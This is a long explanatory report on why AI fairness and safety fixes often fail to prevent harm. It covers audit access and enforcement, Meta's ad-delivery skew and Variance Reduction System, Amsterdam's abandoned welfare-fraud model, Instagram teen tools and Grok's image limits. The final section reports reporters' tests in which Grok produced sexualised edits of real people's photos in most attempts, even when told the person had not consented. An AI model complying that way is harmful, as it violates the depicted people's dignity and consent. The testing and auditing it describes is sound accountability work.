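# Audit access and enforcement in AI safety and fairness: why technical fixes often fail to prevent harm

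## What must happen between a research result and a prevented harm

Companies and public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or inform decisions about people, such as whom to interview for a job, whom to lend to, and which defendants to treat as likely to reoffend. Some of these systems have caused harm. In 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, showed that a commercial risk score wrongly flagged Black defendants as future offenders at a higher rate than white ones. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) lists other cases in which algorithms contributed to wrongful arrests and unjust denials of mortgages, welfare benefits and kidney transplants.

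Researchers have developed many mitigations, which are technical or design changes meant to reduce a harm from an AI system. A mitigation can be as small as removing race from the inputs of a hiring model. Companies have deployed some of these methods, but the harms have often continued. One institutional explanation is that a technical fix prevents harm only if outsiders can check it, someone can compel a remedy when it fails, and the company gains by making it work. This claim is empirical, and there are serious competing explanations.

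### Audits, access and enforcement

An audit is a structured check of a system or an organisation against a stated claim, standard or law. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) adds that auditors must work separately from the engineers who built the system, and that their findings must feed into a judgment that has consequences. A study of bias in a toy model that the researchers trained themselves would not qualify.

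Costanza-Chock and colleagues sort audits by the auditor's contractual relationship with the company. In a first-party audit, a company's own staff examine its product. In a second-party audit, a contractor examines it, as when the consultancy ORCAA reviewed HireVue's job-interview software. A third-party auditor has no contract with the company and may be a journalist, regulator, university researcher or civil rights group. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on auditing in the European Union, likewise counts the big accounting firms as second-party auditors when a developer hires them.

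*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) follows an older convention, under which a supposedly independent body can be a third party even if the company engaged it. Its example is Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit that Facebook engaged to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. By the contract test, that was a second-party audit. People argue about the label because it has commercial value. When pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, advertised a peer-reviewed "third-party audit" of its software, many researchers in the field objected in an open letter because pymetrics had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors.

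Access determines what an auditor can see. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs, white-box access lets them inspect the model's internals, and outside-the-box access covers training data, documents, logs and staff. Enforcement means detecting a breach, proving it, and imposing a remedy or penalty. Few auditors have that power. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, can audit and fine companies, and it fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests systems and publishes standards but cannot penalise anyone.

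### Two measures of an unequal outcome

Suppose a screening tool passes 60 of every 100 men who apply for a job and 42 of every 100 women. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two groups' selection rates, here 18 percentage points. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often, which for women is 42 / 60 = 0.70.

The impact ratio matters because American agencies have used the "four-fifths rule" since 1978. Under this guideline (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally points to adverse impact. Four-fifths of 60% is 48%, so this tool would have to select six more women in every hundred to reach the threshold.

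The gap and the ratio can lead to different conclusions. Rates of 95% and 77% also differ by 18 points, but their ratio is 0.81, so the tool meets the guideline. Rates of 20% and 2% have the same gap but a ratio of 0.10. A company that reports only one of the two numbers can therefore make quite different situations look alike.

The National Law Review, a legal news site, reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, planned to rescind the guideline's interpretive parts. Final action was projected for November 2026, with effect from January 2027. The EEOC said other agencies could keep applying the guideline as before. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal later went to the White House for review.

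### The chain, link by link

Between a published method and a person who is spared harm lie six steps.

1. The method works in tests. Researchers show on a benchmark or on past data that it narrows a gap or blocks a behaviour.
2. The company deploys it. This costs money. Cathy O'Neil, who runs ORCAA, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that "it's expensive to put constraints of fairness onto their algorithms".
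3. It works in use, where the people, the data and the surrounding software differ from those in the test and keep changing.
4. Someone able to see a failure checks it. Before 2019, as Raji and colleagues recount, NIST's regular test of face recognition did not measure differences between demographic groups. For years it missed that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.
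5. The finding reaches someone with the power to act. Facebook's own researchers warned of bias and misinformation on the platform, and the company reportedly suppressed the warnings.
6. The company changes the system.

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, draws a similar sequence as a Markov chain, a diagram of states with a probability attached to each move between them. Someone delegates a task to an AI system. A forum, such as a regulator, a court or the public, then requests an explanation, receives a response and debates it. The forum reaches a judgment and imposes a sanction, and the developer updates the system. Kun argues that there is no accountability without a sanction, however good the explanation.

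If each of the six links holds 80% of the time, independently of the others, all six hold together about 26% of the time (0.8 to the sixth power). Perfecting the method in the laboratory, so that link 1 never fails, raises this only to 33%. For all six to hold together 80% of the time, each would have to hold about 96% of the time.

These figures are illustrative, and their assumptions tend to make them too pessimistic. The assumption that the links are independent is doubtful, since a company that willingly deploys a fix is probably also more willing to repair it. If one common cause drove all six links, the overall chance could be as high as 80%. The calculation also requires every link to hold every time, although a fix that works from the first day prevents harm before any audit. If links 4 to 6 instead serve as a repair route for cases in which links 1 to 3 fail, the chance of ending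 up with a working fix rises from 51% without the repair route to 76% with it.

Perfecting either the three technical links or the three institutional ones raises the chance of preventing harm from 26% to 51%, so the arithmetic gives no reason to favour the institutional explanation. Finding out which links fail most often requires evidence.

### Where the argument came from

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the three papers that made most of the institutional case. The papers use different evidence, but they are not independent sources.

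In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues compare thirteen audit schemes outside AI, including schemes for nursing homes, organic food and company accounts. Every scheme gave auditors some access to confidential information. Outsiders who examined AI products mostly had none, which the paper calls the most significant weakness of AI auditing. Meanwhile, lawmakers were writing rules such as New York City's audit requirement for hiring tools, which the paper groups with policies built around audits that companies commission and control. Raji and colleagues argue that an outside audit may work no differently from an internal one if the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and faces little follow-up. They concede that their evidence from other fields is selective.

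To survey auditors, Costanza-Chock and colleagues identified 438 people at 189 organisations. They received 152 responses, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit, and also interviewed leading figures in the field. Of the auditors, 80% had recommended changes that the company did not make. When asked about unmet needs, 28 of 43 said companies would not commit to fixing problems within a set time. Among second-party auditors, 58% lacked necessary access to data or technical details, as did 50% of third-party auditors and none of the first-party auditors.

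Those percentages come from a small survey of 12 first-party, 16 second-party and 11 third-party auditors, some of whom belonged to more than one group. The 80% figure is the share of auditors who have had a company refuse a recommendation, so it doesn't show how many recommendations companies refuse. Still, the pattern suggests that much of the work of preventing harm remains after an auditor finds a problem.

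Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, civil society groups, governments, law firms and consultancies, and found that only some produced any accountability. Among academic audits of products, models and algorithms, 32.5% of abstracts mentioned some form of the word "bias" and 14% mentioned "accountability". Journalists had the most impact. One of their investigations helped end the use of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich, urban patients. The comparison may overstate journalism's impact somewhat, because the reviewers counted press coverage as an impact and academic work often takes years to show its effects.

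In the same review, Birhane and colleagues concluded that an audit's goal, target, scope and communication could affect its impact much more than its timing or the type of auditor, which complicates the case for outside auditors. They also warned of audit-washing, the use of a weak or narrow audit to give a false impression of accountability. Outsiders' work can be used this way too. Clearview AI, a face recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups, measured by a method it credited to the American Civil Liberties Union, while facing legal action over how it had collected the faces.

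More recent work applies the argument to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of these models still rely on public information and public products. When developers grant deeper access, they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have both expertise in audits and a stake in the demand for them.

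### Rival explanations

Harm may persist because the methods are not good enough. Birhane and colleagues cite critics who find the standard fairness measures too abstract, poorly matched to the law and only loosely connected to what happens to people. If that is the main problem, harm should persist even where a company willingly shows auditors everything and acts on all their findings. Weak methods can also limit audits. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and judge the top two not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. An access law alone would not make these two levels feasible.

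Another possibility is that nobody has properly settled what the harm is. If 60 of the 100 men and 42 of the 100 women in the screening example meet the job's requirements, a tool that picks exactly those people makes no errors but still has an impact ratio of 0.70. The tool can close the gap only by passing someone unqualified or rejecting someone qualified, unless the employer rethinks the requirements. Reid Blackman, who heads the ethics consultancy Virtue, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that a system cannot be fair by every metric at once, so someone has to make an ethical choice among them. Enforcement does not remove the need for that choice, and a regulator who enforces the wrong metric may do damage. Some harms cannot be measured at all. Birhane and colleagues give the chilling effect of surveillance as an example of a harm that audits cannot address.

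Companies may also be able to audit and correct their own systems. In 2018 news broke that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. First-party auditors have the best access, and Raji and colleagues say that internal audits have value but object to relying on them alone. Kun cites pymetrics as an example of good accountability. The company tested each model against the four-fifths rule before delivery, then let university researchers inspect its code. Pymetrics had 30 days to address any negative findings before publication. It passed, with qualifications, but the researchers examined whether it kept its own promises about fairness, not whether its software picked good workers.

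Companies lack a reliable reason to begin internal work. Several people told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that company lawyers discourage audits, since a firm that has not looked for discrimination can more easily deny knowing about it. Some technologists expect the market to provide a reason. Kun describes an argument by Reid Hoffman and Greg Beato that developers should release products without asking permission and correct them as customers respond. Kun objects that this is far too forgiving, given the stakes and the speed at which AI could do harm. Relying on customers is also difficult in a case like hiring, where the customer is the employer. An applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects can't pressure the developer by refusing to buy it, and the employer may never learn of the mistake.

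## Fairness fixes that left unequal outcomes in place

Facebook changed its advertising system to stop discrimination, and the city of Amsterdam changed a model for detecting welfare fraud for the same reason. Outsiders later measured the results of both changes. Facebook acted under legal pressure and gave researchers no special access, while Amsterdam acted voluntarily and opened its records to journalists. If lack of outside access and weak enforcement are the main reasons fixes fail, Amsterdam should have had the better chance of success.

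### Facebook removes targeting options

An advertiser on Facebook first chooses who may see an ad. In 2016 ProPublica placed housing ads that excluded users by "ethnic affinity", although American law forbids discrimination in housing advertising. Lawsuits followed, and in March 2019 Facebook settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance and others. Advertisers offering housing, jobs or credit could no longer target people by age, gender or ZIP code, or by attributes that appeared to describe a legally protected group. Facebook also modified a tool that finds users who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. The limits on housing ads took effect in December 2019, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) from a later case.

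This fix dealt with the advertiser's choices, but Facebook also decides which of the eligible users see the ad. Whenever it has a space to fill on a user's screen, it runs an automatic auction. It multiplies each advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that the user will respond, adds a score for the ad's quality, and shows the ad with the highest total.

Suppose an advertiser will pay $10 for a click on an ad for logging jobs, and Facebook predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. Leaving the quality score aside, the ad is worth 20 cents in an auction to reach a man and 10 cents in an auction to reach a woman. If a rival ad is worth 15 cents in both auctions, Facebook will show the logging ad only to the man, even though the advertiser wanted to reach both.

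In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested whether this happens in practice. They spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads, as any customer could, and ran competing versions simultaneously with the same budget and audience. Rival bids therefore affected every version equally, and only the content differed. Facebook reports the gender of the people an ad reaches but not their race, so the researchers used North Carolina's voter records to build audiences with white voters from one set of media markets and Black voters from another. They could then infer a viewer's race from the market where the ad appeared.

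The researchers ran ads for eleven kinds of job. The audience for lumber work ads was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% women, and the audience for taxi driver ads was 75% Black. Among the housing ads, the Black share of the audience ranged from 51% to 72%. A generic ad unrelated to housing also had an audience that was about 72% Black, so the evidence of skew is the spread between the housing ads, not the 72% figure itself.

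Two further experiments helped explain the skew. When Ali and colleagues varied only the daily budget, from $1 to $50, the audience went from more than 55% men to less than 45%. They had expected this because other advertisers compete harder for women, and ads with small budgets lose those auctions. They also ran ads with pictures that were 98% transparent, which people saw as blank white squares. Across the United States, the audience was still about 60% men for pictures that stereotypically appeal to men, compared with about 45% men for those that stereotypically appeal to women. Viewers could not have reacted to the difference, so Facebook's software was probably classifying the images and predicting who would be interested.

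Ali and colleagues cautioned that their results describe their own ads, not job or housing ads in general. But because their targeting was neutral, removing targeting options could not have prevented the skew they found. Advertisers lost those options, as intended, yet delivery could still produce an unequal audience. A later audit by Piotr Sapiezynski and others found that the modified tool for finding similar users also remained biased. Facebook's parent company, Meta (2023), acknowledged in a technical post that people's interests and activity could affect which groups see an ad even without the banned options.

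The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged Facebook with discrimination in March 2019, over ad delivery as well as targeting. Facebook replied that HUD had "no evidence" that the company's delivery system played a part. Ali and colleagues published such evidence a month later, but Meta did not launch a fix for delivery until January 2023.

### The Variance Reduction System

In June 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice sued Meta, alleging that its housing ads discriminated by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin. Meta settled at once, denying wrongdoing but paying $115,054, the maximum penalty then available under the Fair Housing Act, according to the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* It also agreed to stop offering housing advertisers its tool for finding similar users and to build what became the Variance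 Reduction System (VRS), which covers only sex and estimated race or ethnicity.

1. Meta sets a baseline for each ad. It takes all users who fit the advertiser's targeting and who saw any ad on its platforms in the past 30 days, and it weights each user by the number of ads they saw. If women received half of all those ad views, or impressions, the baseline for women is 50%.
2. Once the ad is running, Meta measures each group's share of the ad's impressions. It takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and ZIP code. For privacy, it adds random noise to the racial totals.
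3. It calculates the variance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's baseline share and its actual share. If the baseline is 50% men and 50% women and the ad's impressions go 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. In other words, Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men.
4. A machine learning model then raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular users, which changes the ad's chance of winning those auctions. The model receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's race or sex.
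5. Meta repeats the measurement and the adjustment for as long as the ad runs.

The targets, which Meta and the Justice Department agreed in January 2023, set the share of housing ads that must stay under a variance of 10% and under a variance of 5%. Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and paid and the Justice Department accepted, checked the results every four months. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024. The results for ads with more than 1,000 impressions were:

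| Variance limit | Required share of ads | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta passed every test. Guidehouse recalculated the figures and got exactly the same results as Meta, but it used totals that Meta had supplied for each ad. It had no user-level data for the period, so it used artificial data to examine how Meta's methods might affect the results. It found that the results were sensitive to the probability threshold for assigning someone to a racial group, and judged Meta's 50% threshold reasonable because it is common practice.

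### An outside test of the system

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports the first independent experiments on VRS. Meta applies VRS to any ad that the advertiser declares to be about housing, whatever the ad shows. The researchers therefore took ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services, and ran each one twice, once declared as housing and once not. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. They repeated every pair on three audiences, separately for race and for gender, which made 36 comparisons.

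Racial variance exceeded 10% in all 18 comparisons without VRS. VRS reduced it to below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Gender variance needed less correction because it was already under 5% in 15 of 18 cases.

This result is partly circular. Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads that ran with VRS, and those ads' audiences will tend to be close to their own average. But a separate check supports the estimate. Black users made up about 43% of the accounts that Meta matched to the researchers' lists and 42% of the average VRS audience.

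Ads with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost the advertiser 12.02% more. The hair product ad normally reached mostly Black users and women, and VRS brought its audience closer to the baseline. In four of six comparisons, it did so while showing the ad to fewer people in both groups. This is called levelling down, where the gap narrows because the better-served group loses and nobody gains. For a housing ad, levelling down would mean fewer people of every race hear about the home.

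The settlement allows this because its targets count impressions, not people. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. Against an evenly split baseline, the ad has a variance of zero, although 100 times as many men as women have learned of the opportunity.

The targets also give a small ad the same weight as a very large one. For race, 19% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions are allowed to exceed the 10% limit. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using public data on 32,867 political ads, assuming that housing ads vary in size in a similar way. The exempt 19% would account for 19% of all impressions if they were chosen at random, but 78.9% if they were the largest ads. There is no evidence that Meta exempted its largest customers. Guidehouse could check, because it receives impression counts for each housing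 ad, but the agreement requires it only to verify the targets.

In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the civil rights group Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) adds that VRS does not address disability, national origin or discrimination against people who belong to two disadvantaged groups. She drew on the work of Imana and colleagues and had feedback from two of them, so the explainer is not a separate evaluation. But her point about coverage follows directly from the settlement. The Justice Department's complaint listed seven protected characteristics, and Meta agreed to measure variance only for sex and estimated race or ethnicity.

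Imana and colleagues tested whether a simpler method could avoid the loss of reach. They divided the $20 budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and ran a separate campaign for each group. In the large majority of comparisons, this reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost per person. Meta forbids advertisers to target real housing ads by gender, so they could not use this method themselves, but Meta could do it for them. The researchers do not present it as a finished solution, because equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, but it suggests that Meta could meet the settlement's goals with less downside for advertisers and users.

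The settlement covers only housing ads, but Meta voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads in 2023. Meta's own account, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), called the extension "another important step". In the most informative experiment, Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad under each label. Its audience was 43 to 44% Black when they declared it as housing, but 55 to 60% Black when they declared it as employment or credit. The latter was close to the 60 to 65% it reached without VRS, and variance stayed above 10%.

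The system worked well where a court could enforce it but barely worked where the company had volunteered to use it, as the institutional explanation predicts. But the evidence is one ad run on three audiences, and the ad was for personal care products rather than a job or a loan.

The settlement's four-year term ended on June 27, 2026, and it is unclear whether Meta still runs the system. In December 2023, Meta promised on its VRS web page to post the reviewer's reports "on an ongoing basis", but the page carries no later update. Unless the parties extended the agreement, it no longer requires Meta to meet the targets or submit to review. The government's promise not to sue over the same allegations also lasted only for the term. The government could in principle sue over Meta's later conduct, but it gave up any claims it already had when the settlement took effect.

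### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Dutch authorities had already harmed innocent people with biased algorithms for finding benefit fraud. Trouw's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI to detect welfare fraud* describes how Amsterdam set out to avoid repeating this. Its model, Smart Check, would screen welfare applications and flag those that deserved a closer look. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more real errors among those it investigated, and treat vulnerable groups fairly.

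Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, examined the model with Trouw and MIT Technology Review, and describes the method and results in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The journalists had spent more than a year fighting for such records elsewhere, but Amsterdam handed over its code and documents as soon as they asked, in early 2023. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' data, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned the totals. The journalists therefore had to place some trust in the city. It could not exactly reproduce all of its own earlier figures, but the results largely agreed with its internal reports.

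Smart Check scored each application on 15 pieces of information, none of which was gender or ethnic background. It sent any application that scored above 0.56 to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city had trained the model on its past investigations, in which caseworkers' prejudices might have shaped the decisions. The training data also contained too many flagged cases. More than half were labeled "investigation worthy", but staff had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients.

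The city also had to decide what fairness meant. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

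The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but against Dutch applicants by the last, because flags against them were more often mistaken. The city chose to equalise the second measure so that needless investigations would burden each group equally.

That choice left other gaps between the groups. The table implies that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch did not merit investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, it would still have flagged 26% of the Dutch applicants who did not merit investigation and 34% of the non-Dutch. A more accurate model could narrow several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in concluding that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another.

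Before deploying the model, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city's human screeners, by contrast, wrongly selected women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants, if anything, slightly less often than Dutch ones.

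The city then reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. It gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality who had been labelled as worth investigating, and to applicants with a non-Western nationality who had been labelled as not worth investigating. It gave the remaining cases less weight. This weakened the statistical link between non-Western nationality and suspicion, including indirect links through apparently neutral information.

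Amsterdam corrected the model for nationality alone. On the test data, Western and non-Western applicants then had almost the same share of false flags, but the gap between parents and non-parents grew. In the Dutch government's register of algorithms, the city said that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it judged applications better than a staff member could. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, believed the early results had vindicated the approach, according to an MIT Technology Review story republished by the Pulitzer Center.

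From June to August 2023 the city used Smart Check on all incoming applications. The earlier bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. The model failed at its main task too, as investigations mostly increased while the chance that one would find something barely changed. In late November 2023 the city announced it was shelving the project.

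Investigations probably rose because the model learned from data in which half the cases were suspicious, so it flagged too many people in a population where few were. The city could have raised the threshold to offset this. The reason the bias reversed is less clear. The reweighting may have overcorrected for the people who applied in 2023, or the investigators may have judged cases differently once the consequences were real. Chance may also account for part of the change, because three months is a short period. The model had replaced human screening entirely, so the city had no comparison group.

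### Method or oversight?

In Amsterdam, a well-informed outsider with the power to order corrections from the start might have insisted on a higher threshold, or on keeping human screening for half of the applicants. These steps would have made the pilot a better test, but there is little reason to think they would have made the model fair. The city already had the data, the documents and the will to correct the model. It followed the field's recommended practice, and the correction still did not work on new applicants. This failure of method supports the rival view that current techniques are not good enough.

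Oversight limited the damage in Amsterdam. The city measured the results by group and dropped the model within three months of the pilot's end, though no regulator or court forced it to. That counts against any strong claim that companies and public bodies repair their systems only when forced, although Amsterdam had unusually good reasons to stop. It earned nothing from the model, it had seen earlier scandals ruin people's lives, and it could easily abandon a pilot. Other public bodies were less careful. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. A failure like Amsterdam's could have gone unnoticed in either place for years.

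Facebook's 2019 fix failed because it addressed only part of the cause. Better access would probably have helped. Outsiders had to buy ads and infer people's race from voter rolls to learn what the company's engineers could have looked up in delivery data they had all along. After the government forced the company to act, Meta built a system that reduced the skew in ad delivery, so a lack of technique was not the only obstacle in the years before.

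The shortcomings of VRS are harder to attribute to limited audit access or weak enforcement. Meta met its targets for housing ads and the reviewer confirmed it, so stricter enforcement of the same targets would not have shown housing ads to more people. The negotiators had chosen a poor measure of the harm. A reviewer with access to data on reach and cost could have reported the problem, but fixing it would still have required reopening the agreement.

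VRS may well have fallen short for job and credit ads because its use there was voluntary, and researchers could test this cheaply. In the experiments by Imana and colleagues, each pair of ads cost $40. Repeating the comparison with real job ads, and with many more of them, would show whether VRS is really so much weaker when it is voluntary. Repeating the housing test now would show whether VRS still has an effect on housing ads after the legal duty has ended.

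## Safety features that left users exposed

The fixes at Facebook and in Amsterdam ran in the background and required no action from the people they were meant to protect. Many consumer safety features depend much more on how people use a product. A company can demonstrate at launch that such a feature works, but whether it prevents harm also depends on how many people have it switched on, how well it holds up over long use, and how well it resists attempts to defeat it. Instagram's tools for teenagers, the limits on image editing in the chatbot Grok, and ChatGPT's safeguards for people in crisis each fell short in at least one of these ways.

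### Instagram's tools for teenagers

Meta began moving teenage Instagram users to Teen Accounts in September 2024. These accounts are private by default, restrict who can message the user, and apply the strictest filter for sensitive content. They remind the user to leave the app after 60 minutes of use each day and mute notifications from 10 pm to 7 am. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings.

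Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director turned whistleblower, tested whether the tools worked. He ran a first round in March 2025 and a second in June and July with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University. They published the results with three child-safety groups in Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025).

The testers started from Meta's own list of 53 safety announcements. They dropped four that were not mainly about safety and two for methodological reasons, which left 47. For each tool they wrote a scenario and an expected result, then ran it on iPhones with accounts posing as a teenager, a supervising parent, or someone seeking unwanted contact with a teenager. They tested the teen accounts when new and again after two weeks, and rated each tool by a fixed rule:

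| Rating | Rule | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Red | No longer available, or easy to evade in under three minutes | 30 (64%) |
| Yellow | Works, but with a serious limitation, such as being off by default or only reducing the harm | 9 (19%) |
| Green | Works as described | 8 (17%) |

All eight tools for sensitive content were rated red. Even on the strictest setting, Instagram recommended sexual, violent and self-harm content to the test accounts. Its search protections for self-harm and eating disorders often failed, sometimes because Instagram's search suggestions led to the material. Of the 24 tools against unwanted contact and bullying, 13 were rated red and five green. The filter for offensive words let one teen account send another an abusive message urging suicide.

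In 2021, Meta announced that adults could no longer message teenagers who did not follow them, but in March 2025 an adult test account could still do so. By the second round of testing, Meta had fixed the block without an order from a court or regulator, and it worked as described. However, Instagram still recommended that teenagers follow adult strangers, who could then message any teenager who did.

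Meta said the report misrepresented its efforts on teen safety, according to the Associated Press. It had objected to the methods of earlier tests. When the Wall Street Journal found in 2024 that Instagram recommended sexual videos to teen test accounts, a Meta spokesperson called the work "an artificial experiment" that did not match how teenagers use the app. In 2025 the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, reported that 97% of the videos recommended to an account posing as a 15-year-old girl were likely to be harmful. Meta criticised that study's "limited methodology".

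The objection is partly valid. Test accounts can show that a safeguard fails but not how often it fails real teenagers, and Fairplay and its partners make no claim about frequency. Their rating rule is strict: a tool that cut a harm by 90% could earn only a yellow, and a tool that Meta had withdrawn counted as red. The 64% is therefore a share of announced tools, and the share of harm that got through could be higher or lower. Some of the groups involved also campaign for the Kids Online Safety Act, a US bill, though Cybersecurity for Democracy does not endorse legislation.

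Meta could settle the matter, because it surveys users about bad experiences and records how they use each feature. The few internal estimates that have become public are discouraging. The report cites Meta's estimate that fewer than 1% of users report their harmful experiences and that only 2% of those who report get help. By these figures, reporting helps at most two in every 10,000 people who have a harmful experience.

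Other companies' tools have similar problems. In a follow-up study of four platforms, 51 of 86 child-safety features failed, according to the researchers' summary for the Social Science Research Council. The researchers checked whether each feature worked and whether a child could realistically use it, so a working tool buried deep in the settings counted as a failure.

Meta made much larger changes once it was in court. In August 2026 four states took the company to trial in California over harm to children, with Béjar as the first witness. Less than ten days later Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia, without admitting wrongdoing. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) puts the cost at about $18 billion over ten years, with about 30% conditional on YouTube and TikTok accepting similar limits and making matching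 payments.

The settlement replaces some reminders with hard limits. Teen Accounts used to suggest a break after an hour, but teenagers now lose access after two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook unless a parent lifts the limit. The apps also block them from midnight to 6 am by default. Direct messages are exempt from both rules. According to ABC News' *Meta's new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026), teenagers or their parents must still choose to turn off autoplay or replace the personalised feed with a chronological one. Béjar objected that time limits don't change what Instagram recommends during those two hours. He was more positive about the new age checks, which come with accuracy targets and independent testing, "because I think Meta should be measured on effectiveness, not effort".

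Meta and a committee of attorneys general must agree on an independent auditor, who will have access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that Meta must draw up a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds, but need not follow the auditor's other recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit that studies online platforms, told them that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, parents will still depend on outsiders with test accounts to learn whether the tools work.

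### Grok's limits on images of real people

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is available within the social network X and separately. In the summer of 2025, xAI added an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content. Around the end of the year, X users began asking Grok to alter photos of real people to show them in underwear or sexual poses. Grok produced tens of thousands of sexualised images of women and girls without their consent, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

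The company first limited who could make images. On January 9, 2026, Grok began telling X users that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit pictures. Fortune (2026) noted that card details could in theory make abusers easier to identify, but that regulators, experts and victims did not consider the restriction a solution. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the separate Grok app still made images for free.

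On January 14 X announced a second set of limits, including technical measures to stop Grok from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The changes blocked Grok from putting sexualised images in public posts on X and added further restrictions in unnamed places where such images are illegal. Officials generally applauded the announcement, according to *Grok still produces sexualized images*, a Reuters investigation carried by the Irish Examiner.

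Outsiders soon found that the problem continued. LBC, a British radio station, reported that Guardian reporters had used Grok's separate image tool to turn photos of clothed women into videos of them undressing. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found that Grok could still generate sexualised images of people after January 14, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026).

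Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reported the most systematic of these tests. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded clothed photos of themselves or colleagues and asked Grok for sexualised or degrading edits. In some requests they said that the person had not consented, was vulnerable or would be humiliated. In mid-January Grok complied in 45 of 55 cases (82%). A second round days later produced a lower but still significant rate, according to Benzinga, a financial news site.

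Reporters chose these requests to probe the system's limits, so the 82% does not estimate how often ordinary users got such images. Two small rounds of testing also cannot show whether xAI improved the system in between. But when a user states that the person in a photo has not consented, Grok has enough information to refuse without inferring the user's intentions.

Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing such images in the same large numbers, so the second set of limits seems to have worked in public. This probably reduced harm, since fewer strangers saw each picture, but a user could still make an image in private and share it. The difference between public and private results also suggests that xAI had a way to block such images but did not use it everywhere, although a filter for public posts might not work as easily in private chats.

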